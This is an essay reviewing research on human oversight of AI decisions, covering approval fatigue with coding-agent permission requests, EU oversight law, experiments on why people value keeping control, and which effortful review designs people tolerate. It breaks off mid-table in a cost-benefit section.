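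About a quarter of human comments on code written by AI agents were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix an error, compared with under 2% on code written by people. A reviewer might give such an instruction after reading the code carefully or instead of doing so.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers scrutinize AI work more closely. Across the 278,790 review conversations studied in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code. In a survey of 239 practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less. But respondents reported largely the same checks for AI-written and human-written code, so the lower trust may not change much in practice.

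#### Permission for each action

AI coding agents also ask for permission before they run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the tool approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate, like a high override rate, is not by itself evidence of carelessness.

Anthropic also tested carelessness directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. One permission request in each session contained a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

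A decline like this is expected when errors are rare and requests are many. But different testers saw the command at different points, so some of the decline could come from differences between them, such as faster clickers getting through more requests. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people guarding their own projects might do better than 13.6%. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing these requests with automatic checks.

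Some users remove the step. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and that 62% of users have used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn tool makers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may reflect fatigue. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked fewer of these actions than case-by-case approval did.

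### What the law requires, and what a click proves

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but even then people can demand that a human intervene.

The word "solely" gives organizations a reason to put someone at the end of an automated process, even if that person does very little. Official guidance is meant to prevent this by requiring that the human's involvement be more than a "token gesture".

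Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much, interpret its output, and override or stop it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

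Article 14 mostly covers what an overseer must be able to do, and it sets no minimum for how many errors the overseer must catch. A company could meet many of its requirements with a clear screen, a training course and a stop button, and still have a reviewer like Anthropic's testers.

A company can't tell from an approval log whether its reviewers used their judgment. The entry for a refused claim might show a name, a time and the word "approved". The reviewer may have read the file and agreed, clicked without reading it, or had doubts but approved the refusal because rejecting it required a written reason and forty claims were waiting. To tell these cases apart, the company needs other evidence, such as how many deliberately planted errors its reviewers reject.

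Ben Green makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). He examined 41 policies and found that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them. By assuming that they can, the policies also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms.

Suppose a welfare office wants software that flags recipients for fraud, and critics point out that it flags many innocent people. The office replies that a caseworker will review every flag, which weakens the objection. But the caseworker gets a hundred flags a day and approves nearly all of them, so the review provides a false sense of security. When an innocent family loses its benefits, the office and the software company can blame the caseworker who approved the flag, even though the caseworker has the least power over the software.

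Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that its planned oversight works. The public would also have to approve the plan. In Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025), he again said that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

Even if Green is right, a reviewer who catches half of the errors is better than none, provided the company would have used the AI anyway. The harm he describes arises when the promise of a reviewer leads people to accept a system they would otherwise have rejected, or to stop improving it. The second flaw he identifies depends on the first, so it applies less where an organization can show that its reviewers catch most errors.

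### Compulsory checks that work

Some compulsory checks have good results. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports how often a hospital's software stopped unsuitable prescriptions, depending on the level of the alert:

| Alert level | Number of alerts | Share of prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
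| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

Fewer than 3% of the alerts were mandatory, so doctors saw them rarely enough to take them seriously. An alert's level also seems to matter. The researchers say that prescriptions for an inappropriate condition were more likely to go through because the hospital had downgraded the alerts for them to reminders.

If a mandatory alert prevents a doctor from issuing the prescription, however, the 96.9% mostly reflects that block and not necessarily the doctor's attention. Blocking a prescription can be a good way to protect patients from a clear error, because it doesn't depend on a tired doctor noticing anything, but it would be a poor approach when the doctor might know better than the software.

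A checklist for inserting catheters had an even clearer effect on patients. Infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days after 16 to 18 months, according to The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* This is a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements may have contributed. But hospitals could judge the checklist by counting infections, and the study ran far longer than Ontario's three months.

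Compulsory checks that stay effective differ in a few ways from those that become less effective over time. They look for a specific fault, such as a contraindicated drug, whereas a code or claims reviewer has to look for anything that might be wrong. They either rarely interrupt people or take little time. When they fail, the failure has a visible result, such as an infection.

In Anthropic's figures for a single tool, users rejected 3% of requests to run individual actions but 39% of the plans that the AI proposed before starting work. Plans come up less often and concern something users have opinions on. Users may have rejected plans because they wanted something else, rather than because they caught an error, but the rejections show that they were not approving plans by reflex.

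The claims review could change in a similar way. Suppose that half of the AI's errors come from misreading the date on a policy. A reviewer who only compares two dates needs about 10 seconds per claim, or 17 minutes a day. If they never miss a mismatch, they catch one error a day, as many as they caught in five hours of reading whole files. They would miss all other kinds of error, so the company would need a different check for those.

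## Do people value keeping the decision for its own sake?

Many people do, at least when they give up little to do so. In two well-known experiments, participants gave up roughly 8% to 17% of their expected winnings to keep an outcome in their own hands. Handing over a decision usually saves mental effort, but keeping control in these experiments took hardly any extra thought, so people may want the final say and still resent the work of reaching a decision.

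### Separating the decision from its results

A claims handler who won't let the AI decide may expect to be right more often than the AI. In that case keeping the decision has instrumental value, meaning that it leads to better results. It has intrinsic value if the handler would keep the decision even when handing it over led to equally good or slightly better results.

Valuing a decision for its own sake is hard to distinguish from other motives, because someone who overrates their own skill or dislikes an unfamiliar risk will also hold on to the decision. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) separated these motives with a two-part experiment in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*.

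In the first part, two players shared a project. Whoever held the decision right chose which version of the project to run and how much to spend on raising its chance of success. One player, the principal, started with the right. She stated what she would do if she kept it, and the lowest chance of success at which she would let the other player decide. The other player committed to a chance of success without knowing her minimum. If it met her minimum, the right passed to that player, and otherwise the principal kept it.

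Her best strategy was to state her true minimum. If she set it too high, she might keep a decision she would rather have handed over, and if she set it too low, she might lose the decision on terms she disliked. So at her stated minimum, keeping the decision right and handing it over should have been equally attractive to her. That minimum is the probability she required to give up the right.

The second part turned the price into money. Keeping the right gave the principal a known chance of a known payoff, and so did handing it over at her minimum, so each option amounted to a lottery. The researchers offered her both lotteries with no decision attached and asked for the smallest sure sum she would take instead of each. With invented figures and a $20 prize, her answers might look like this:

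| | Keeps the decision | Hands it over at her minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning $20 | 50% | 60% |
| Average winnings | $10 | $12 |
| Sure sum she would take instead | $9 | $11 |

She considered the two lotteries equally good when the first came with the decision. Without the decision, she values the second lottery $2 more than the first, so the decision itself must have been worth about $2 to her, or 22% of $9. Overconfidence can't explain the difference because the chances are stated, and dislike of risk can't because it affects both sure sums.

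Most of Bartling and colleagues' participants valued keeping the decision for its own sake. On average, the lottery they gave up by keeping it was worth about 17% more to them than the one they got.

The principal's choice also affected the other player's earnings, so she may have enjoyed having power over someone or disliked depending on them. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) compared independence from others, power, and self-reliance as motives in France and Japan. In both countries, only self-reliance had a significant effect.

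### Betting on yourself

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, measured whether people want their earnings to depend on their own performance, which is slightly different from wanting to keep a decision. Participants bet on either themselves or a partner answering a quiz question correctly. Based on their own estimates of the odds, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they cared only about money. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets.

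An earlier draft, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), describes the method in full. Participants looked at each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they, or their partner, would get it right. They learned only afterwards that they would be betting on these questions. In each of ten choices, they bet on either one of their own questions or one of their partner's to win $20, with their two estimates shown on the screen. Someone who rated herself at 50% and her partner at 55% would therefore expect to win $1 less (5% of $20) by betting on herself.

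Suppose she makes these choices:

| Her own chance | Partner's chance | Average cost of betting on herself | Her bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | None (she gains $2) | Herself |
| 50% | 50% | $0 | Herself |
| 50% | 55% | $1 | Herself |
| 50% | 65% | $3 | Partner |

If a person would pay $1 for control but not $3, the researchers put her premium at the midpoint, $2. By this method, the average premium in the draft was $1.19. It fell to $0.62 when they counted the premium as zero for everyone who had never knowingly made the worse bet.

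These averages hide large differences between people. By the stricter count, of the 69 people whose choices followed a consistent rule, 18 would pay for control, 6 would pay to avoid it, and 45 would do neither. Many of those 45 still had a mild preference for control. Among those who faced choices with equal odds, most bet on themselves in every such choice.

The published 64.9% may also overstate the premium. In the draft, that figure comes from a separate group of 22 people who bet without estimating any odds. People who could see their estimates on the screen bet on themselves 59.9% of the time, only 3.6 points more than their beliefs implied. Owens and colleagues think seeing the numbers discouraged people from making an obviously worse bet. If so, many people do want control, but the wish is weak enough to fade when they can see that keeping control is the worse bet.

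Another possible explanation is that people know their own abilities better than a stranger's and prefer odds they understand. To test this, the researchers gave some participants more information about their partner. The average individual premium did not fall, although the effect across all bets almost disappeared in the group with the most information. A few people in that group repeatedly bet on their partner against their own estimates, which may account for the difference.

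### Forecasts that people can adjust

People who know that a forecasting formula makes mistakes often reject it, even when it forecasts better than they do. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect formula if they could adjust its forecasts.

In the first of three studies, 288 people predicted how 20 high school students had ranked on a math test. They could use a statistical model's forecasts, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Some had to accept the forecasts unchanged or do without them. Others could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, or overrule 10 of the 20. People who could make changes chose the model considerably more often, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result.

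This may only show that people wanted to correct the model's mistakes. An adjustable forecast is also never a worse option than a fixed one, since people can leave it unchanged. The second study is more informative because it varied how much people could change the forecast. If they mainly wanted to fix errors, a small limit on changes should have appealed to them much less than a large one. Their choices hardly depended on the limit, so Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control, but not necessarily a lot.

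In the third study, people were about as satisfied with limited adjustments as with unlimited ones. Those who could adjust the model's forecasts also thought more highly of the model and were more likely to choose it later. Limiting the adjustments led to better forecasts in the long run, because people's changes often make a good forecast worse.

*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* offers one explanation for both the adjustable forecasts and the bets. On this view, people want to be an author of what happens to them, and a small contribution may be enough to satisfy them.

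### An AI that advises, coaches or decides

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested how much control people want over a current kind of AI. In groups of three, 243 participants traded colored chips that were worth different amounts to each player. On each turn, one player proposed a trade and the other two accepted or declined. Each group played three games, with a different kind of help in each:

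- The Advisor recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- The Coach waited for the player to draft a move and then commented on it.
- The Delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't change or stop it.

All three kinds of AI used the same language model, and players could choose not to use it on any turn. Afterwards, players said which kind they would want if they played again. The table shows the group's gains as a share of the most it could have earned, compared with groups that had no AI.

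| | Player has the last word | Player must work out a move first | Share who preferred it | Change in the group's gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Yes | No | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | Yes | Yes | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | No | No | 19% | +8.4 points |
| No AI | Yes | Yes | 21% | – |

The Advisor was the most popular choice, though not with a majority. The Coach did not differ significantly from the Delegate in popularity.

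The evidence that delegation earned the most is weaker than the evidence that people preferred the Advisor. The Delegate's gain was significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after correction for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The groups without AI came from an earlier experiment and earned about 54% of the possible gains. Adding the Delegate's 8.4-point gain gives 62%, which is more than the 59.5% that the AI earned in simulations where it played every seat. Since players used the Delegate for fewer than half of their offers, some of its advantage may be luck.

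Zhu and colleagues blame the Advisor's poor results on the "human filter", because players changed 29% of the offers it drafted, usually making them more cautious. But accepted trades that began with the Advisor's help were worth almost as much as the Delegate's (3.20 against 3.29). The gap was larger for trades that players proposed by themselves, which were worth 2.68 in Advisor games and 3.11 in Delegate games. Better offers from the Delegate may have improved everyone's trading, or good negotiators may have been more likely to play by themselves in Delegate games.

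The experiment also doesn't measure how much people would give up to keep control. The instructions deliberately omitted the fact that the AI negotiated better than people, so it was prudent to want to check its moves. Each player's own gain from having the Delegate was small and not statistically significant, so few could have noticed it. Players who preferred the Advisor often said that it was effective, and many also mentioned control. One wrote, "I also like that I still have full control."

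### When people would rather not decide

Some people would rather hand off a decision, particularly one they could be punished for. In *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), participants could choose a fair division of money, choose an unfair one, or delegate the choice to someone else. Other participants could then punish people for the result. Delegating shifted the blame, and the wish to avoid punishment was a strong motive for it. People might also delegate to avoid regret, but the experiment measured only blame.

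Claims handlers may therefore want to decide an ordinary claim themselves and hand over one that will anger the customer whatever the decision. An AI that only advises could suit them in both cases, because they make the final decision but can say that the AI recommended it if it goes wrong.

People also hand decisions to algorithms when blame isn't involved. In an earlier experiment by Dietvorst's team, most participants chose to rely entirely on an algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance. They became reluctant only after seeing it make mistakes. Logg, Minson and Moore argue in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's.

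The premium depends on the task as well. Korting, an economist who studied whether people would let others control their electricity use, found an average premium of 9% to 32% above the decision's instrumental value. The premium varied with the stakes and with how likely people were to lose control. Ferreira and colleagues found in experiments that people in France and Japan both valued control and had the same main motive. Culture may still matter, but these results give no reason to think so.

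### The right to decide without the work of deciding

These results are compatible with effort aversion if people want the right to decide more than the work of deciding. The earlier experiments fit this idea because keeping control took little or no extra thinking. Owens and colleagues' participants answered the same quiz whichever way they bet. In the forecasting study, people who chose the model's fixed forecasts still had to enter their own. In Bartling and colleagues' game, participants improved their chance of success by paying money rather than by concentrating harder.

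The negotiation experiment comes closer to a test because it varied who had the last word separately from how much work players had to do. The Advisor and the Coach both left players the last word, but nearly three times as many people preferred the Advisor, so people didn't care only about having the last word. The Advisor, which did most of the thinking, was also more popular than the Delegate, which saved players the most work, so they didn't care only about avoiding work either.

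The Coach's low score may have other causes. Players had 60 seconds per turn and waited about 10 seconds for the AI, which was especially awkward when they had to draft a move first. They may also have found the feedback unhelpful, since only 30.5% changed their offer after receiving it. The 21% who wanted no AI reported less mental effort than the others, so the work may have been light for them.

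If the idea is right, it makes different predictions for three kinds of judgment-preserving design.

**Advice on request** lets people decide whether to see the advice, which should make it easy to accept, but they may prefer to set the terms once rather than ask each time. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), 66 people solved sliding-car puzzles. In one version they clicked a button whenever they wanted the AI to make some moves. In the other they chose in advance how long they could be idle before it stepped in. Performance was about the same in both versions, but people thought better of the AI with the timer. Setting a timer gives up little control and saves people from having to ask, but it may not preserve their judgment, because the AI may interrupt someone who has stopped moving cars to think.

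**A veto** should be even more popular. Zhu and colleagues suggest showing the AI's planned move and carrying it out unless the user objects in time, though they did not test this. The user would have the last word without having to do anything. For the same reason, people might welcome a veto but rarely use it, just as reviewers approve work without examining it. The forecasting results suggest that even a very limited power to object could make people feel involved, so their satisfaction would be weak evidence that they were checking the AI's moves.

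**Compulsory reasoning** should be the least popular of the three. An insurance claims handler who has to write an opinion before seeing the AI's suggestion keeps the final say but can't choose how much thought to give the claim. Reminding the handler that the decision is still theirs shouldn't help much, because the ordinary design also lets them make the final decision. The 2021 nutrition experiment only loosely fits this prediction because participants liked the forcing designs almost as much as the ordinary ones. However, the forced steps were short, and participants chose from a list rather than writing an argument.

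A stricter test would add the one combination missing from the negotiation game, in which the person has to reason and the AI then decides. In the claims office, the handler would write an opinion on each file and the software would settle the claim. If people want the right to decide more than the work of reasoning, they should like this design least.

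## What makes an effortful design tolerable?

Keeping the final say doesn't make reaching a decision any less work, so designers also need ways to make that work tolerable. The best evidence is for effort that ends in success. In one experiment, people who worked through their mistakes with a Socratic tutor found the session less frustrating than people who read explanations, although it took them nearly twice as long. Requiring effort only in the cases that need it also looks promising, but the main test relied on information that no real AI system has. The evidence on other remedies, such as explaining what a step is for, is mostly indirect.

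### Effort that ends in success

Asher and colleagues recruited 400 adults online who couldn't write an equation for a three-sided fence along a river. Everyone practiced on three related problems, sketching each fence and then typing an equation. Only the feedback differed. The first group saw the correct equation. The second and third also read an explanation, which was general for the second and came with an AI-written note on the person's own mistake for the third. The fourth entered a chat with a Socratic tutor.

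In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one side has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. A participant treated the gate as a whole side and wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be with no gate, and then whether the gate took up the entire side. The participant then worked out the correct equation, 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. If someone hadn't found the correct equation after six replies, the tutor gave it to them.

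| | Correct answer only | General explanation | Explanation of own mistake | Socratic tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of practice | 6.8 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| Test score on practiced skills | 41% | 48% | 42% | 54% |
| "The practice session was frustrating" (1 to 6) | 3.13 | 3.23 | 3.05 | 2.53 |
| Session felt draining or took too much effort (1 to 6) | 2.71 | 2.98 | 2.85 | 2.40 |

The tutored group found the session less frustrating (by 0.39 standard deviations) and less costly (by 0.38) than the two explanation groups did (p = 0.002 for both). Asher and colleagues had preregistered the opposite prediction, that tutoring would feel more costly and teach no more.

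The learning gain is less certain. The tutored group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the explanation groups on the practiced skills, a barely significant difference (p = 0.048), and did no better on the two questions that went beyond those skills. The gain is also partly due to the weak score of the group that read about its own mistakes. The tutored group scored six points higher than the group given only the general explanation.

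The tutor probably felt less frustrating because it let people succeed. Tutored participants solved about three-quarters of their 297 problems, 91 on the first try and another 131 with the tutor's help. People in the explanation groups solved just under a third and had no second try at the rest. Tutored participants who corrected more of their mistakes were also less frustrated, but this could be because more capable or more cheerful people stuck with the questions.

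#### Why these participants didn't mind

Everyone in the experiment had to attempt each problem before getting any feedback. The comparison therefore can't show whether people resent being asked for a first answer, the step that many forcing functions add. It shows that once people have made a mistake, they would rather fix it with help than read about it. By then they have a reason to want help, unlike a claims handler whose first answer may have been right.

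Participants also had no easier tool at hand. They earned the same $4 regardless of performance, and the page had no button for skipping to the answer. The researchers excluded 10 people whose typing suggested that they had used AI to cheat, so the ratings leave out some of the people most inclined to take shortcuts. In contrast, university students with a Socratic programming assistant could open another chatbot, and some did. The six-reply limit may also have made the design more tolerable, since it kept participants from going in circles as some of those students did.

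Unlike the explanations, the tutor returned people to the problem, broke it into smaller questions and praised their progress. Friendly praise alone might reduce frustration. The explanation groups also practiced for only about seven minutes. With six more minutes, they could have tried several more problems and might have learned as much as the tutor group.

The design would be hard to copy in a claims office because the tutor already had the correct equation. Software that guides a handler toward the AI's answer would lead them to the wrong decision whenever the AI had misread the policy, and the handler might be more confident in that decision after reasoning their way to it.

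### Giving part of the answer

Some designs give people part of the answer in the hope that they will accept a smaller task more easily. In the 2025 experiments described earlier, partial explanations reduced overreliance, but less than full ones did. De Jong (2026), who led the experiments, adds in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that participants engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to reason for themselves and relied on the AI's suggestion otherwise. Partial answers may therefore help least in the hardest cases, where people are least sure of themselves.

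An explanation can also steer people when it comes without a recommendation. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. In some versions, the AI gave a reason without naming a choice. When the AI was wrong, its reason was true but irrelevant. For a man who wanted to become more flexible, it might mention that running would make him work as hard as he could, which favors the wrong set.

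When the AI gave only reasons, people low in need for cognition learned more than when it also gave a recommendation, but they also relied on it more when it was wrong. Both differences were modest (p = 0.04). People may think more when they have to draw the conclusion themselves, but still draw the one the reasons suggest.

Participants don't seem to have minded the extra step. In the 964-person experiment, enjoyment, mental demand and trust did not differ significantly between this version and the others. But the task was short and had only two options, so working out which one a reason supported took little effort.

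### Effort only where it pays

Requiring the same effort on every case wastes most of it when the AI is usually right. Suppose the AI misjudges 25 of every 100 claims and a first-answer step takes two minutes. The company could use the step only on claims that some warning signal picks out, such as low confidence on the AI's part:

| Where the handler must answer first | Minutes spent | AI errors covered |
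|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 200 | 25 |
| 30 claims chosen at random | 60 | 7 or 8 |
| 30 claims chosen by a fairly good signal | 60 | 18 |
| The 25 wrong claims, chosen by a perfect signal | 50 | 25 |

With the fairly good signal, the company saves 70% of the time the step would take if used on every claim, and still covers 72% of the errors. But seven errors remain among the 70 claims without the step, and the handler may check those claims less carefully than before, taking the absence of the step as a sign that the AI is right.

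Buçinca and colleagues tested a more elaborate version with the exercise task. The software could give no help, a recommendation with reasons, reasons alone, or a recommendation on request. To learn which worked best, the researchers first gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of help and recorded their answers. They then applied offline reinforcement learning, which learns a rule for acting from existing records, without experimenting on new users.

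The rule distinguished 64 situations, defined by the person's need for cognition, their knowledge, the topic of the question and whether the AI was right. When the aim was accuracy, the rule in effect chose the kind of help that had most often led to a correct answer in each situation. When the aim was learning, it scored each kind of help by whether people correctly answered later questions alone.

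The accuracy rule worked in two new experiments with 316 and 964 people. People high and low in need for cognition both did significantly better with it than when they always received a recommendation and reasons. In the larger experiment, it also worked better than help chosen at random. People high in need for cognition were 75% accurate in the first experiment, compared with 71% for the AI alone, and people low in it were 77% accurate in the second, compared with the AI's 73%. The learning rule was less reliable. People low in need for cognition learned more with it than with the accuracy rule in the first experiment but not in the second.

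The large flaw is that the software knew when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues made this simplification deliberately and call it unrealistic. In those cases the accuracy rule usually withheld help, so people usually didn't see the bad advice. With only two options, software that knows the AI's choice is wrong also knows the right answer, so it wouldn't need a person at all. The experiments therefore show that hiding bad advice helps people, but not how much of the gain would remain with an ordinary confidence score.

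The ratings were modestly encouraging. In the first experiment, people trusted the rule that suited their group significantly more than constant recommendations, and enjoyed it more, though not significantly. In the second, enjoyment, mental demand and trust did not differ significantly between versions. People who learned more did not enjoy the task less in either experiment, and in the first, those low in need for cognition who learned more enjoyed it more. But these findings about learning and enjoyment, like the correlations from 2021, compare individuals rather than designs.

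### A step that ends once the thinking is done

Su and colleagues adapted the friction to the person's progress instead of to the AI's mistakes. Their essay chatbot unlocked its writing mode once the draft argued for a position, so someone who started with a clear view could unlock it quickly. A ring on the screen filled up as the draft progressed to show writers how much more they had to do.

Su and colleagues also found no significant difference in total time between groups. Writers with the adaptive chatbot spent longer on the essay and less time on a second task, in which they looked for errors in AI-written passages without help. AI text made up 27% of their essays on average, compared with 47% for writers with the ordinary chatbot.

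To test whether adapting the step mattered, the researchers matched each person in the timed group to someone in the adaptive group and unlocked both chatbots after the same delay. The adaptive group sent more prompts (7.70 against 5.40) and finished the error-spotting task faster. The two groups were similarly accurate at detecting flawed passages and had about the same share of AI text in their essays.

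This comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers recruited the timed group later instead of assigning people to it at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Also, 34 of the 94 people in the timed group finished without getting the writing mode, 14 of them because a timer failed. The extra prompts suggest engagement, but they don't show that writers preferred the adaptive version to a plain wait.

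A company could also relax a step as an employee improves. But De Jong points out that the software would then have to assess each person's competence, which takes away some of their control over their own development. If it got this wrong, it would hold experienced staff back or leave beginners without enough support.

### Explaining what the effort is for

If people dislike a step because they can't see its benefit, explaining it should help, as the physics researchers advise teachers to do. The tutored adults in the fence experiment reached a favorable view by themselves. They agreed 0.52 standard deviations more strongly than the explanation groups that the session had prepared them well, probably because they had just solved the problems. A claims handler rarely sees such a result and may have more need to be told about the benefit.

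The AI experiments described so far can't show how much explaining the purpose of an effortful step affects people's tolerance of it, because none of them gives everyone the same step and explains its purpose to only half the participants. An experiment that did this should also include a useless step, such as a wait with nothing to think about. If the explanation raises ratings of the useless step just as much, it has made people more tolerant without helping them tell useful steps from useless ones.

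People can believe that help works when it doesn't. In the fence experiment, participants who received an explanation or tutoring rated their feedback as more effective than those who saw only the correct equation did, but the explanations did not reliably improve test scores.

The message could also offend. De Jong notes that a step meant to prompt independent reasoning assumes that the user needs support to think critically. An experienced handler who reads that the step "helps you avoid careless approvals" learns mainly that the company considers them careless. It might be better to show handlers their own record, such as how many AI errors they caught last month. The company would first have to find out which decisions were wrong, for example by rechecking a sample of files.

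### Letting people choose the amount

People often want some control over a tool, so they may mind effort less when they can adjust it. The same constraint can also suit one purpose and get in the way of another, as Chen and Gero found with their six effortful chatbots. Someone developing an argument may welcome questions that would only delay someone fixing a typo.

People who can choose when to get AI help differ in how often they ask for it. When Buçinca and colleagues offered AI suggestions behind a button, people high in need for cognition opened them 52% of the time, and people low in it only 21%. The second group therefore saw fewer of the AI's errors but also missed more of its correct suggestions, which were three times as common.

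In the writing experiment, writers who had done the required thinking could choose between a guiding mode and an easier one that writes text. About half never used the easier mode, and 12 of those who switched to it went back to the guiding mode. Because they had already done the thinking, their choices don't show what they would have picked at the start.

The sliding-car puzzle experiment suggested that people may be more comfortable choosing in advance than choosing each time. Researchers could use Su and colleagues' matching method to separate the pleasure of choosing from the merits of the setting. One group would choose how often they must give a first answer, and each person in a second group would get a setting chosen by someone in the first. If the choosers were happier, it would be because they had chosen.

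### Rewarding accuracy

Incentives can make the effort worthwhile by increasing the benefit. In the earlier claims example, reading the file raised the chance of a correct decision from 75% to 85% and took 2 points of effort. Because reading adds a tenth of the value of a correct decision, it is worthwhile only if that value is more than 20 points. A bonus for accuracy could raise the value above this threshold. A speed target raises the threshold instead. If each file the handler reads also loses them 1 point in missed targets, the threshold rises to 30.

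People may tolerate an effortful design better when a correct answer is worth more to them, and there is some indirect support for this. In the maze experiments, people over-relied on the AI less as the payment for a correct answer rose. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, also notes that people over-rely less when a right answer is worth much more to them. But these results concern whether people check the AI, not whether they accept a compulsory step. Someone who already has a good reason to check might find the step redundant.

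At work, the incentives often favor speed. De Jong argues that professionals with productivity targets have little room for reflection, and that companies will feel pressure to adopt a rival tool that offers the same AI without the friction. If so, a bonus for individual employees won't keep an effortful design in use, because their employer has a reason to drop it.

### Getting used to it

People might mind a step less after a few weeks, once it becomes routine. But the thinking it prompts can fade along with the annoyance, so researchers need to track both. De Jong warns that people may learn to answer a repeated prompt without engaging with it, as they do with repeated security warnings. A handler who has stopped complaining about the first-answer box may have started typing "refuse" in it without opening the file.

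Two studies described earlier give little reason for optimism. The middle schoolers in Tennessee came to use their tutor less per minute of practice, and Anthropic's testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command late in a session. Neither study asked people whether their annoyance had faded, and the permission requests in Anthropic's study were simple approvals rather than prompts to reason.

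Designers could vary the prompts so that people don't get used to them as quickly. De Jong cites a 2015 brain-imaging study on how people habituate less to security warnings that change their appearance. Changing how a question looks might hold people's attention for longer, but it also makes the step harder to learn, and people already found the 2021 forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones.

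Even a prompt that keeps working could leave people dependent on it. A doctor who questions an AI diagnosis only when prompted to give a second opinion may stop when the hospital changes its software. Researchers could test for this by removing the prompts after some months and checking whether doctors still catch the AI's mistakes.

### The remedies compared

The ratings column in the table covers only what people said about a design, because they could not refuse it in most of these experiments.

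| Remedy | Effect on performance | Effect on ratings | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide people to a correct answer after a mistake | 0.24 standard deviations better on practiced skills, no gain beyond them | Less frustrating and less costly | Good for ratings, moderate for learning: one preregistered experiment in a single session, with no equal-time comparison |
| Give part of the answer | Less overreliance than with no explanation, but more than with a full one | No significant difference in enjoyment or mental demand when the AI gave reasons alone | Moderate for performance, limited for ratings |
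| Withhold help when the AI is wrong | More accurate decisions in two experiments | More trust in the first experiment, no significant difference in the second | Good that it can work, weak for real systems, which don't know when they are wrong |
| End the step once the person has done the thinking | Less AI text in essays than with an ordinary chatbot, similar accuracy at spotting flaws to a plain delay | More effort, no detectable loss of satisfaction | Moderate against an ordinary chatbot, weak against a plain delay |
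| Explain what the effort is for | Unknown | Unknown, though people who succeed often see the benefit themselves | Indirect |
| Let people choose the amount | About the same with a timer as with a button in one puzzle experiment | Better for the timer | Weak: 66 people, and both versions gave them some control |
| Pay for accuracy | Less overreliance | Unknown for compulsory steps | Moderate for checking, indirect for acceptance |
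| Give people time to get used to it | Use or vigilance may decline | Unknown | Weak: indirect evidence from optional tutoring and permission requests |

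## Is it a mistake to turn down an effortful design?

Turning down an effortful design is often not a mistake. When an AI is right 95% of the time and a mistake costs $100, checking its work is barely worth two minutes of a person's time. When the AI is right 99% of the time, the same check can make decisions worse. Refusal is harder to defend when other people pay for the mistakes, or when the person refusing has never measured how often the AI is wrong.

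### What a check is worth

A person who checks an AI's answer may correct a wrong one or spoil a right one, and spends time either way:

net gain = [(chance the AI is wrong × chance of fixing it) − (chance it is right × chance of spoiling it)] × loss from an error − cost of time

Suppose a first-answer step adds two minutes to each insurance claim, or $1 of the handler's time at $30 an hour. The handler fixes 40% of the AI's errors and overturns 1% of its right answers, and each wrong decision costs $100.

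| AI accuracy | Errors fixed per 100 claims | Right answers spoiled per 100 claims | Change in accuracy | Value per claim | Value after paying for time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
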